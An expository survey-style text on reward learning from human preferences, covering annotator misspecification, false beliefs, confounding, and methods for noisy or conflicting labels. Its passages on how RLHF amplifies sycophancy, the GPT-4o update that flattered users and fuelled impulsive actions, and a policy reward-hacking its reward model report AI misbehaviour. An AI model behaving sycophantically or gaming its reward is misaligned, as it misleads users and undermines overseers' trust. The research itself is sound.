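Any model of annotators will be partly wrong, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study this for rewards inferred from human demonstrations.

For any finite set of demonstrations, a person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have a reward very different from the inferred one. The squared error in the reward's parameters can be more than half the largest possible. Such a person departs from the model only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which barely affects the overall match. This result requires a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two responses.

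Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for an option must never make a person who already prefers it switch to something else. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × average divergence

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the condition holds, and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts from the true reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the error.

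In the length example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that annotators who don't care about length will choose the longer of two equally good responses 50% of the time. If a bias makes them choose it 56% of the time, the error is small, with a divergence of 0.007, and the reward model learns a false weight of 0.24. If they choose it 95% of the time, the divergence is 0.49 and the false weight is 2.94.

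Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. The ten people who played tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A model that assumes skilled play may therefore put the pad too close to the crash site. As the researchers made their model behave more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position improved steadily.

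Hong and colleagues' result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's. They show that a nearly correct model of people leads to a nearly correct reward, but they assume that the data determine a unique reward once the model is correct. Hong and colleagues also don't provide a way to tell from behaviour alone whether the model is nearly correct.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming people were noisily rational harmed reward inference far more than the kind of irrationality did when the observer knew which kind it was. Some kinds even made rewards easier to infer. The wrong assumption can mislead an observer when, for example, a short-sighted person takes a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes foresight concludes that the two rewards are about equally good, a mistake that knowing about the short-sightedness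 prevents.

### Comparing outcomes or comparing decisions

A developer can also mistake a reasonable way of comparing two responses for a strange preference. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would probably prefer the second. A developer who assumes that annotators add up rewards would have to explain that choice as a mistake or a preference for scraping the car.

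The alternative is to assume that annotators judge by regret, which is how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Knox and colleagues compared the two assumptions on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, in a delivery game like the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later used. Regret predicted new preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward. Neither model predicted them very well, since guessing gives a loss of 0.69.

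The difference was larger when the researchers used the preferences to train an agent. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced nearly optimal behaviour more often than the total-reward model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The researchers had even collected extra pairs to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them. However, they had taught the participants the game's rewards and excluded people who misunderstood the task, so the results don't show how untrained annotators would compare clips.

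The wrong assumption can also leave the reward badly underdetermined. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't affect comparisons of total reward between clips of equal length, so both versions imply the same preferences under a total-reward model. But in the second version, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Under a regret model, the two versions imply different preferences because the best behaviour differs. Knox and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, labels based on regret are always enough to identify the best behaviour.

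The two models make the same predictions if both clips start from the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness, so the distinction matters mainly for agents that take many steps. The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognise the best behaviour, which becomes less realistic as tasks get harder.

### False beliefs that look like preferences

Annotators may also misunderstand the situation in which a system acts. The earlier experiments by Dandekar and colleagues changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) changed people's beliefs about the world while keeping the goal the same.

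In a randomised trial, 211 people helped plan a route for an elf trying to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. One group read that the ground was stable, and the other that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Participants then compared routes, corrected routes, and placed obstacles to block an elf's planned route and force a new one. They never saw the elf move, so they couldn't find out whether their beliefs were correct.

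The instructions changed the feedback by about one standard deviation. Participants' answers to a question about the risk of slipping accounted for a little over half of this change on maps that looked grassy and about a third on maps that looked icy. The rest may reflect beliefs that the question missed, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers tried to limit the second possibility by describing the ground without recommending a route. They found no significant difference among the three types of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would not avoid the problem.

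Shaheen and colleagues didn't train a reward model, but the rewards in their game show how one could mistake a false belief for a preference. The game deducts 1 point for each step and 100 for falling into a hole. On slippery ground, the elf has a one in three chance of slipping towards the hole from a tile beside it, so stepping there loses about 33 points on average. Someone who believes the ground is slippery will take a ten-step detour to avoid that tile. If the ground is actually stable and the reward model is built on the assumption that everyone knows this, it can fit the detour only by giving tiles beside holes a penalty of at least 10. A robot trained on this reward would keep taking detours on safe ground.

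The same could happen with text. An annotator who wrongly believes that a medicine is dangerous may prefer the response that warns against it, even though both the annotator and the developer want patients to recover. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) expect such errors to become more serious as AI systems take on tasks that people struggle to evaluate. They propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs explicitly, so that a developer can account for them when interpreting feedback. As with any model of annotators, the developer needs some evidence of what those beliefs are.

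### When the same people ask and judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out a further difficulty in datasets where users judge the answers to their own prompts. A user's expertise can affect both the prompt and the judgement. This is a form of confounding, because expertise can then create a misleading association between the two.

Suppose half of users are experts, who choose the more accurate answer 90% of the time. The other half are beginners, who choose it 55% of the time because they can't spot the errors. Experts write 90% of the technical questions and beginners write 90% of the basic ones. The table shows what a reward model would learn.

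| Questions | Users choosing the accurate answer | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 86.5% | 1.86 |
| Basic | 58.5% | 0.34 |

The learned reward gives accuracy more than five times as much weight in answers to technical questions as in answers to basic ones. In this example, the difference arises entirely from who asked, because the type of question has no effect on anyone's judgement. A policy trained on this reward would have little incentive to answer basic questions accurately, and those questions come mostly from the users least able to notice a mistake.

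The labels are ambiguous here too, because beginners may not care much about accuracy, or may be unable to tell when an answer is inaccurate. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not help distinguish the two.

Assigning annotators to questions at random would remove the confounding. Half of the annotators for each type of question would then be experts, and 72.5% of labels would favour the accurate answer for both types.

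The person who asked a question usually knows best what they wanted from the answer, but under random assignment a stranger has to guess. Random assignment also spreads the beginners' mistakes evenly across the questions without correcting them.

### How policy training amplifies a small bias

Hong and colleagues set a limit on the error in the reward, but not on the damage that error can do, because some environments greatly amplify small errors. Training a policy can also amplify them.

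In the running example, the learned weights are 1.65 for accuracy and 1.29 for length. Making a response one unit less accurate and two units longer changes its reward by

−1.65 + 2 × 1.29 = 0.93

The policy gains from this change, although only 41% of annotators would choose the longer response if they judged as before. An answer can almost always be made longer, even when it is completely correct and can't be made more accurate. If annotators want length, some of them will welcome the result, but if they mistake length for quality, the policy learns to exploit that mistake.

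The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far this goes. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two responses above were equally likely before training, then with β = 1 the policy produces the longer, less accurate one 72% of the time, as often as the reward model predicts annotators will choose it. With β = 0.1, it does so 99.99% of the time.

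Even a weak bias can therefore dominate a policy's behaviour. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user in 30% of its responses, and the reward model scores agreement 0.24 higher, about the largest single-feature effect that Sharma and colleagues found.

| Penalty (β) | Responses that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

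The calculation assumes that the responses are equal in every other way. Even when they are not, agreement becomes more common as training starts to move the policy if agreeable responses have a higher average reward than the others. That higher reward may come from another trait, such as politeness, rather than from a direct preference for agreement. The direction of the change depends on the average reward gap, and its size depends on both the gap and the penalty.

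*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account of how preference optimisation amplifies sycophancy. According to the paper, many evaluations have documented sycophancy, in settings from political questions to medical advice and theorem proving, without identifying its cause. Earlier experiments found that some types of sycophancy can become stronger after RLHF, and suggested that preference signals favouring agreeable responses might be responsible. The paper bases its method for reducing sycophancy on the amplification mechanism, whereas most earlier methods were empirical.

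*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. The company didn't publish separate tests of each change, so we can't tell from this case how much the ratings contributed. Users also rated single responses rather than comparing them.

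OpenAI's tests before the release had not exposed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals did not show whether users would still have approved of the responses after learning that the model was telling them what they wanted to hear.

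## Methods for learning from conflicting labels

Methods for handling conflicting labels differ mainly in what they assume about the conflict. Some assume one of the labels is wrong and try to remove or outweigh it. Others assume both labels may be right, or that the annotators were answering different questions.

One conflicting pair from the running example is enough to compare these methods. Response A is more accurate, response B is longer, and 59% of annotators choose A. An ordinary reward model trained on every label gives A a reward 0.36 higher than B's.

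### Majority votes

The simplest correction is to collect several votes on each pair and keep only the winner. For this pair, A wins 66.5% of the time with five votes and about 97% of the time with 101. A reward model trained on the winners therefore learns a gap of 0.69 with five votes per pair and about 3.4 with 101, even though the annotators' preferences are the same in both cases.

Majority voting gives the right result if everyone prefers A and the votes for B are mistakes, because more evidence should make the model more certain. If the annotators actually disagree, voting labels the pair as if they agreed.

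Voting also can't correct a bias that most voters share. The length bias from the earlier example, which switches 20% of the votes for the shorter response to B, raises B's share to 52.8%. B then wins 55% of majority votes among five people and 71% among 101, so adding voters makes the biased result more likely.

### Flipping, smoothing and margins

When a pair has only one label, developers can combine scores from several reward models instead of votes from several people. Wang and colleagues averaged the gaps from their ten reward models and tried reversing the 10% of labels with the lowest averages.

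In the running example, slips on easy pairs have the lowest gaps and make up 2.5% of all labels. Reversing the 10% of labels with the lowest gaps corrects all of these slips, but the other 7.5% are votes for the longer response on conflicting pairs, nearly all of them deliberate. The reversals raise A's share on conflicting pairs from 59% to 74%.

Label smoothing leaves the labels in place but trusts them less. For a smoothing parameter α, the loss on each label becomes

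−(1 − α) log σ(gap) − α log(1 − σ(gap))

Label smoothing with α = 0.1 shrinks the best-fitting reward gap on the 59/41 pair from 0.36 to 0.29. On a pair where everyone agrees, the gap stops at 2.2 instead of growing without limit, so memorising a label reduces the loss by less. Smoothing has the same average effect as reversing a share α of the labels at random, so it can't correct a bias towards one kind of response.

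The third technique, an adaptive margin, trains the model toward a larger gap on pairs where the ten models already produced one. The published formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so the intended loss is presumably −log σ(gap − margin). If the margin is the average gap from the first round, the best-fitting gap on the 59/41 pair doubles to 0.73, and the model predicts that 67% of annotators will choose A. Every other gap in the example also doubles, which moves the model's predictions further from 50% but leaves its ranking unchanged.

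Wang and colleagues trained policies on the resulting rewards and used GPT-4 to compare them with a policy trained the ordinary way. The table shows how often each new policy won and lost; the remaining comparisons were ties.

| Change to reward training | Harmlessness: won / lost | Helpfulness: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 22% / 6% | 21% / 21% |
| Flip 10% | 66% / 10% | 20% / 20% |
| Flip 10% and margin | 59% / 6% | 28% / 16% |
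| Soft labels and margin | 69% / 7% | 24% / 16% |

Flipping greatly improved harmlessness but, on its own, did not improve helpfulness. Perhaps the suspect harmlessness labels were more often mistakes and the suspect helpfulness labels more often reflected taste, but the experiment doesn't test this. Wang and colleagues say that flipping and smoothing work if developers can accurately identify the noisy labels, which a vote among models can't guarantee.

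### Correcting for a known flip rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, the loss can allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a correction of this kind in 2024 for direct preference optimization. For a flip rate ε, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips, so with enough data the result equals the loss on clean labels. If a share s of the recorded votes favours A, the corrected loss leads the model to predict a share of (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For the 59/41 pair, the prediction depends on the assumed flip rate:

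| Assumed flip rate | Predicted share for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 5% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 20% | 65% | 0.62 |
| 40% | 95% | 2.94 |

Annotators in the example make mistakes 5% of the time. Setting the method's error rate to 5% corrects for those mistakes and recovers the true 60/40 disagreement between the two groups. A developer who regards the length group as noise might set the rate to 40% instead, and the model would then favour A as strongly as it favours the better response on an easy pair.

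But the same rate applies to the whole dataset. On easy pairs only 5% of votes dissent, so any assumed rate above 5% implies that more than 100% of annotators prefer the better response. The loss then keeps falling as the gap grows, and the scores increase until something else stops them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare how strongly each method pushes the scores in *When Human Preferences Flip*. Under the corrected loss with a rate of 10%, every label pushes its own gap upward with a strength of at least 0.125, however large the gap. Smoothing subtracts from the push and shrinks the gaps, even when it starts from the same estimate of label noise.

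### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Xu and colleagues argue that the chance of an error depends on what the annotator is reading. Their method, Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO), applies the earlier formula for random flips but estimates a separate flip rate ε for each pair.

A logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the language model, and the rewards implied by the current policy. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the policy.

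The estimated flip rate has a large effect on the result for the 59/41 pair. With the same votes, an estimate of 40% implies that 95% of annotators truly prefer A, while an estimate of 60% implies that only 5% do, because the method then treats most labels as reversed.

Xu and colleagues prove that their loss has the same minimum as training on clean labels if the flip rates are accurate. They also prove that the regression converges to the right flip rates if the preference model is accurate. Each proof assumes what the other is meant to provide, so neither guarantees success when both are unknown. With 20% of labels reversed in the HH Golden dataset, training the flip model first as a warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%.

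FA-DPO also can't represent the one-sided length bias in the running example, because it gives a pair the same flip rate whichever response the annotator would have chosen. It suits errors that become more common when responses are long and tiring to read.

The experiments mostly used simulated flips. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback for a model with 1 billion parameters.

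| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Corrected loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

These flips were unusually easy to learn. The researchers used a logistic model to give each pair a flip probability, then reversed the label of every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. FA-DPO's own flip model has the same form, although its only inputs in these tests were the lengths. Without added flips, FA-DPO still had the highest accuracy, but its policy beat the starting model in 66.9% of comparisons, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO.

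*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly changes how rational the model assumes annotators to be. In the usual formula, a rationality coefficient multiplies the reward gap before the logistic function turns it into a probability. When the coefficient is low, a choice is weak evidence about the reward. Suppose a developer suspects length bias and halves the coefficient only for votes for B. The best-fitting lead for A rises from 0.36 to 1.23, and the model predicts that A is chosen 77% of the time. If those votes for B came from people who want long answers, the developer has discounted their preference.

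### A loss that gives up on some labels

The ordinary loss pushes hardest on the labels that most contradict the current scores. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, propose a loss that does the opposite. Their Soft-TAC loss on each label is

1 − tanh(α × gap)

where the gap is the chosen option's reward minus the other's, and α sets how sharply the loss responds. The curve flattens at both ends. With α = 1 and a gap of −5, a label pushes the scores with a strength of about 0.0002, compared with 0.99 under the Bradley-Terry loss.

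The loss is also symmetric: the losses for the two possible labels on a pair add up to a constant. On the 59/41 pair, the average loss is 1 − 0.18 tanh(α × A's lead), which keeps falling as A's lead grows, so the model's confidence in A becomes as high as it would be if everyone had chosen A.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that label noise doesn't change the best reward as α becomes very large, as long as the flip rate is below one half on every pair, even if it varies between pairs. The result also requires that some reward fit all the clean labels, an assumption the researchers state for their noise-free theorem. For example, suppose a reward can satisfy only one of two kinds of pair, and the first kind makes up 55% of the data. With clean labels, the best reward satisfies the first kind. If annotators reverse 40% of the labels on those pairs and none on the others, the net weight of the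 first kind falls to 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11, against 0.45 for the second, so the best reward now satisfies the second kind even though every flip rate is below one half.

The condition also fails when a bias is widespread. If A is the right answer and the length bias raises B's share of the labels to 52.8%, most labels are wrong and the model learns to assign B a probability near 1.

The clearest experimental result comes from the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The experiment used 1,429 comparisons, each preferring the faster lap, to learn the reward's weight on progress along the track. Under the ordinary loss, comparisons that the model couldn't fit cancelled the ones it could, and the weight settled at 0.5. Soft-TAC ignored the comparisons that the model couldn't fit and learned a weight of 7. Its agents averaged 271 seconds a lap, compared with 278 under the ordinary loss.

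With human judgements in two simulated robot tasks, the advantage was not statistically significant. Each annotator in those tests had a separate reward model, so the results don't show how the loss handles conflicts between people. None of the experiments involved language models.

### Tracing labels with a trusted sample

Another approach starts with a small set of labels that the developer trusts. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how the reward model's loss on that set would change if one training label counted slightly more. The estimate for label i is

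influence = −(gradient of trusted loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of loss on label i)

A gradient gives the direction in parameter space in which a loss rises fastest, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive influence means the label makes the model worse on the trusted set. Developers can review or reverse the labels with the highest influence.

To test this, Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed some labels to favour longer or more sycophantic responses. The method separated the reversed labels from the rest with an AUROC of 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. It also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o did at the same false alarm rate, and it worked with as few as 50 trusted pairs.

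The researchers then applied the method to the original labels and had people check the 100 it ranked as most harmful and another 100 chosen at random.

| Verdict | Most harmful 100 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Label wrong | 47 | 13 |
| Label right | 38 | 69 |
| Tie | 15 | 18 |

The method finds labels worth rechecking, but reversing all 100 automatically would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38. It therefore works better as a guide for reviewers than as a replacement for them.

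Which votes look harmful depends on the trusted set. For length, Min and colleagues chose 2,629 pairs in which the better response was both short and helpful. With that set, every vote for B on the 59/41 pair looks harmful, whether it came from a careless annotator or someone who wants detail. With a set of thorough answers, the votes for A could be flagged instead. When the trusted pairs came from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the AUROC for length bias fell from 0.80 to 0.62.

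A second experiment simulates an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who score responses on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity but weight them differently. Influence estimates from Alice's 432 comparisons showed which of Bob's 8,218 labels were pulling the reward model away from her judgements. After Bob adjusted his weights, his agreement with Alice improved by 15.8%. The experiment explicitly defines Alice's priorities as correct, so Bob's count as mistakes. That may be reasonable for medical advice, but it is harder to justify for the length of a story.

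### Soft labels

A developer who thinks both sides may be right can keep the split. A soft label records the share of votes for A, and the loss weights the two possible outcomes by their shares:

−0.59 log σ(gap) − 0.41 log σ(−gap)

This is lowest at a gap of 0.36, the same as when training on every vote separately.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares soft labels with majority labels. One of its measures is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and a model that always predicted 50% would score 0.25. The results are for reward models with 3 billion parameters on the RewardBench and PPE-P benchmarks.

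| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 59.3% | 0.236 |
| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Neither kind of label is consistently more accurate, but majority labels produce worse probabilities on PPE-P. They also did worse in policy training, where the policy trained on majority-label rewards soon deteriorated through reward hacking (raising the reward without giving better answers).

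Soft labels require several votes per pair, and with five votes the share preferring each response can only be measured in steps of 20 percentage points. Their main limitation is that a Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two responses' rewards, so it still can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

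A distributional reward model can represent that difference, because it predicts how much judgements of a response vary as well as how good the response is on average. The common version gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The probability of choosing A is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional preference learning uses ordinary preference labels to train a reward model that predicts a mean and a spread for each response. But a 59/41 split between two responses fixes only the ratio of the difference in their means to their combined spread, at 0.23. The means could differ by 0.23 with a combined spread of 1, or by 0.91 with a combined spread of 4, and the split would be the same.

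Zhang and colleagues add information about how strongly each annotator felt. Their model draws a difference in reward for each annotator and converts it into a label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Those cut-offs separate the two explanations:

| Judgement | Spread of 1 | Spread of 4 |
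|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 10% | 44% |
| A slightly better | 29% | 10% |
| Tie | 37% | 10% |
| B slightly better | 19% | 9% |
| B significantly better | 4% | 27% |

In both columns, 59% of the differences favour A. Most people in the first population find the responses close, while the second contains large groups with strong, opposing views.

The researchers trained their model to match the full set of annotators' judgements on each pair. They classed a pair as divisive when the difference in means was small and the predicted spread was large. The table compares this method with the older one and with ordinary reward models.

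| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and spread, ordinary labels | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and spread, strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over scores of 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the AUROC for detecting divisive pairs rises from 0.46 to 0.62 with no loss of accuracy. Besides using a spread, the older method ignored ties and treated the two responses' rewards as independent, so the spread itself probably didn't cause its low accuracy.

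The method in the last row predicts how annotators' scores for each response are distributed, and treats a response as divisive if both the lowest and highest scores are likely. It detects disagreement best but needs separate scores for each response.

An AUROC of 0.62 is still modest, and its margin of error is about 0.08 because the MultiPref test set has so few divisive pairs. A developer could use the model to choose pairs for further annotation, but would miss many conflicts if they used it to try to remove them all.

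### Anchoring the mean and the spread

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* deals with the same ambiguity differently. It first shows that comparisons can't determine the means and spreads, because doubling all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The proposed method adds two yes-or-no labels for each response, recording whether it passes a low standard and a high one. Suppose the standards are at rewards of −1 and 1. If 84% of judgements put a response above the low standard and 16% put it above the high one, a normal distribution that fits these figures has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two standards give two equations for the mean and standard deviation, so the paper can prove that the solution is unique.

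Existing datasets lack these labels, so the labels were made by scoring each response with another reward model or a language model and applying two cut-offs to the scores. With labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RewardBench accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.4% for MultiPref and from 79.4% to 83.8% for HelpSteer3. On PPE-P, accuracy fell slightly for MultiPref, from 59.3% to 58.2%, and rose slightly for HelpSteer3.

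The proof assumes that the two standards are applied by the population whose judgements vary, but the experiment sets them as cut-offs on a language model's score. That score is one judgement, so cut-offs on it can't show how many people would call a response good. The extra accuracy may come partly from copying a stronger model's judgement. Having several people apply the two standards would test the method more directly.

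The researchers also found that policies did better when they chose responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean. This penalises spread, so a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 has a lower 10% quantile than one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The penalty is sensible if spread signals a risk of harm, but it also lowers the score of any answer that one group loves and another dislikes.

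### A reward for each group

If the dataset identifies each annotator's group, the reward model can take the group as an input and learn separate weights for each group. It can then represent who prefers what, which the spread alone doesn't show. As shown earlier, this resolves the conflict on the 59/41 pair and leaves only the slips.

When groups aren't recorded, a mixture model may be able to infer them. MiCRo (2025) fits several reward functions to ordinary comparisons, then weights them according to the context. But anonymous comparisons sometimes can't reveal the groups, and a model may not generalise if each group judged only one kind of prompt.

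Using separate rewards also requires working out which one fits a new user. In the running example, one well-chosen comparison is nearly enough. Someone who picks A on the conflicting pair has a 97% probability (0.57/0.59) of belonging to the accuracy group, and someone who picks B has a 93% probability of belonging to the length group. An easy pair would not help, because both groups answer it the same way. Real preferences divide much less neatly, and Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on reward models for diverse preferences relied on simulated disagreements. A separate reward for each group also preserves any bias the group has, so a group that mistakes length for quality would get padded answers.

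### Asking a clearer question

Some conflicts arise because annotators use different criteria. Developers can reduce these by stating the criterion before the comparison, as Liu and colleagues did for Skywork-Reward-V2.

If the instructions for the 59/41 pair tell labelers to judge accuracy, and half the length group follows them, A's share rises from 59% to 77%. If the whole group follows them, it rises to 95%. The labels then measure accuracy more reliably, but the length group still prefers longer answers, and the instructions keep that preference out of the dataset.

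Asking annotators to score each quality separately lets others decide later how much each one should count. HelpSteer2 includes human scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In Min and colleagues' experiment, Alice combines these scores with weights of 1.04, 0.46, 0.47 and −0.33, which HelpSteer2 had chosen to do well on RewardBench. Anyone who disagrees with the penalty on verbosity can see it and change it, which isn't possible when annotators give only a single overall choice. The disadvantages are that annotators have more work to do and someone has to choose the weights.

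Two further changes take little extra work when developers are already collecting several judgements. The first is to record how strong each preference is, which lets developers distinguish annotators who are nearly indifferent from annotators who disagree with each other. Annotators may use the scale differently, though, so one person's "significantly better" can be another's "slightly better". The second is to keep individual labels, with an anonymous identifier for each annotator, so that developers can choose a method later. They can turn five votes into a majority label or a soft label at any time, but they can't recover the votes if they kept only the majority label.

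Collecting more annotations per pair reduces the number of pairs a fixed budget can cover. Zhang and colleagues suggest a distributional reward model because it is cheaper than collecting several annotations for every pair. The model must still be trained on some pairs that have several annotations.

### Labels from language models

Developers can also replace annotators with a language model. This removes much of the visible conflict, because one model applies roughly the same standards each time. If the model always chose A on the 59/41 pair, the dataset would show complete agreement.

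A good judge would call more ties on pairs that divide people. The table shows how often Zhang and colleagues' judge, which used a standard prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark, named a winner. It adds ties and the most divisive pairs to the earlier results.

| Human judgements | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
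| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge identified many ties, so it wasn't simply avoiding that option. But it picked a winner about as often on the most divisive pairs as on the pairs people agreed about. Newer judges may do better, and asking a judge how people would split might give a different result from asking which response is better.

The judge's scores also consistently favored certain kinds of responses. When people disagreed about whether to comply with a request or refuse it, the response that complied won 68% of the time and lost 18%. Among refusals, those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while those that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22%. For ambiguous prompts, responses covering several interpretations scored 8.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for responses that asked what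 the user meant.

A reward model trained on these labels would learn the judge's position on questions that divide people, with no minority votes to show that anyone disagreed. The same problem affects evaluation. Zhang and colleagues used their distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. In 21 of them, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred compliance every time. They recommend removing divisive examples from general tests of ability, so that a developer with a cautious but consistent refusal policy isn't scored lower for it.

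### Whose dissent counts as error

The 59/41 pair shows why a developer can't avoid the choice by trying every method and keeping the one that scores best on held-out labels.

| Method | Predicted share for A |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing, α = 0.1 | 57% |
| Soft labels | 59% |
| Corrected loss, 5% flip rate | 60% |
| Majority of five votes | 67% |
| Adaptive margin | 67% |
| Reversing the lowest 10% of labels | 74% |
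| Corrected loss, 40% flip rate | 95% |
| Soft-TAC | Approaches 100% |

All of these methods pick A, so each would correctly predict 59% of new votes on the pair. Predicting 59% gives an average loss of 0.68 and predicting 95% gives 1.26, so soft labels do better on the ordinary loss. But that comparison assumes a good model should predict the votes for B. A developer who considers those votes mistakes would want to test on corrected labels, where the 95% prediction would have the lower loss.

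Choosing a method for learning from conflicting labels means deciding which annotators' disagreement to treat as error. Researchers have to make the same decision for the test labels as for the training labels, and they can't derive it from any loss function.
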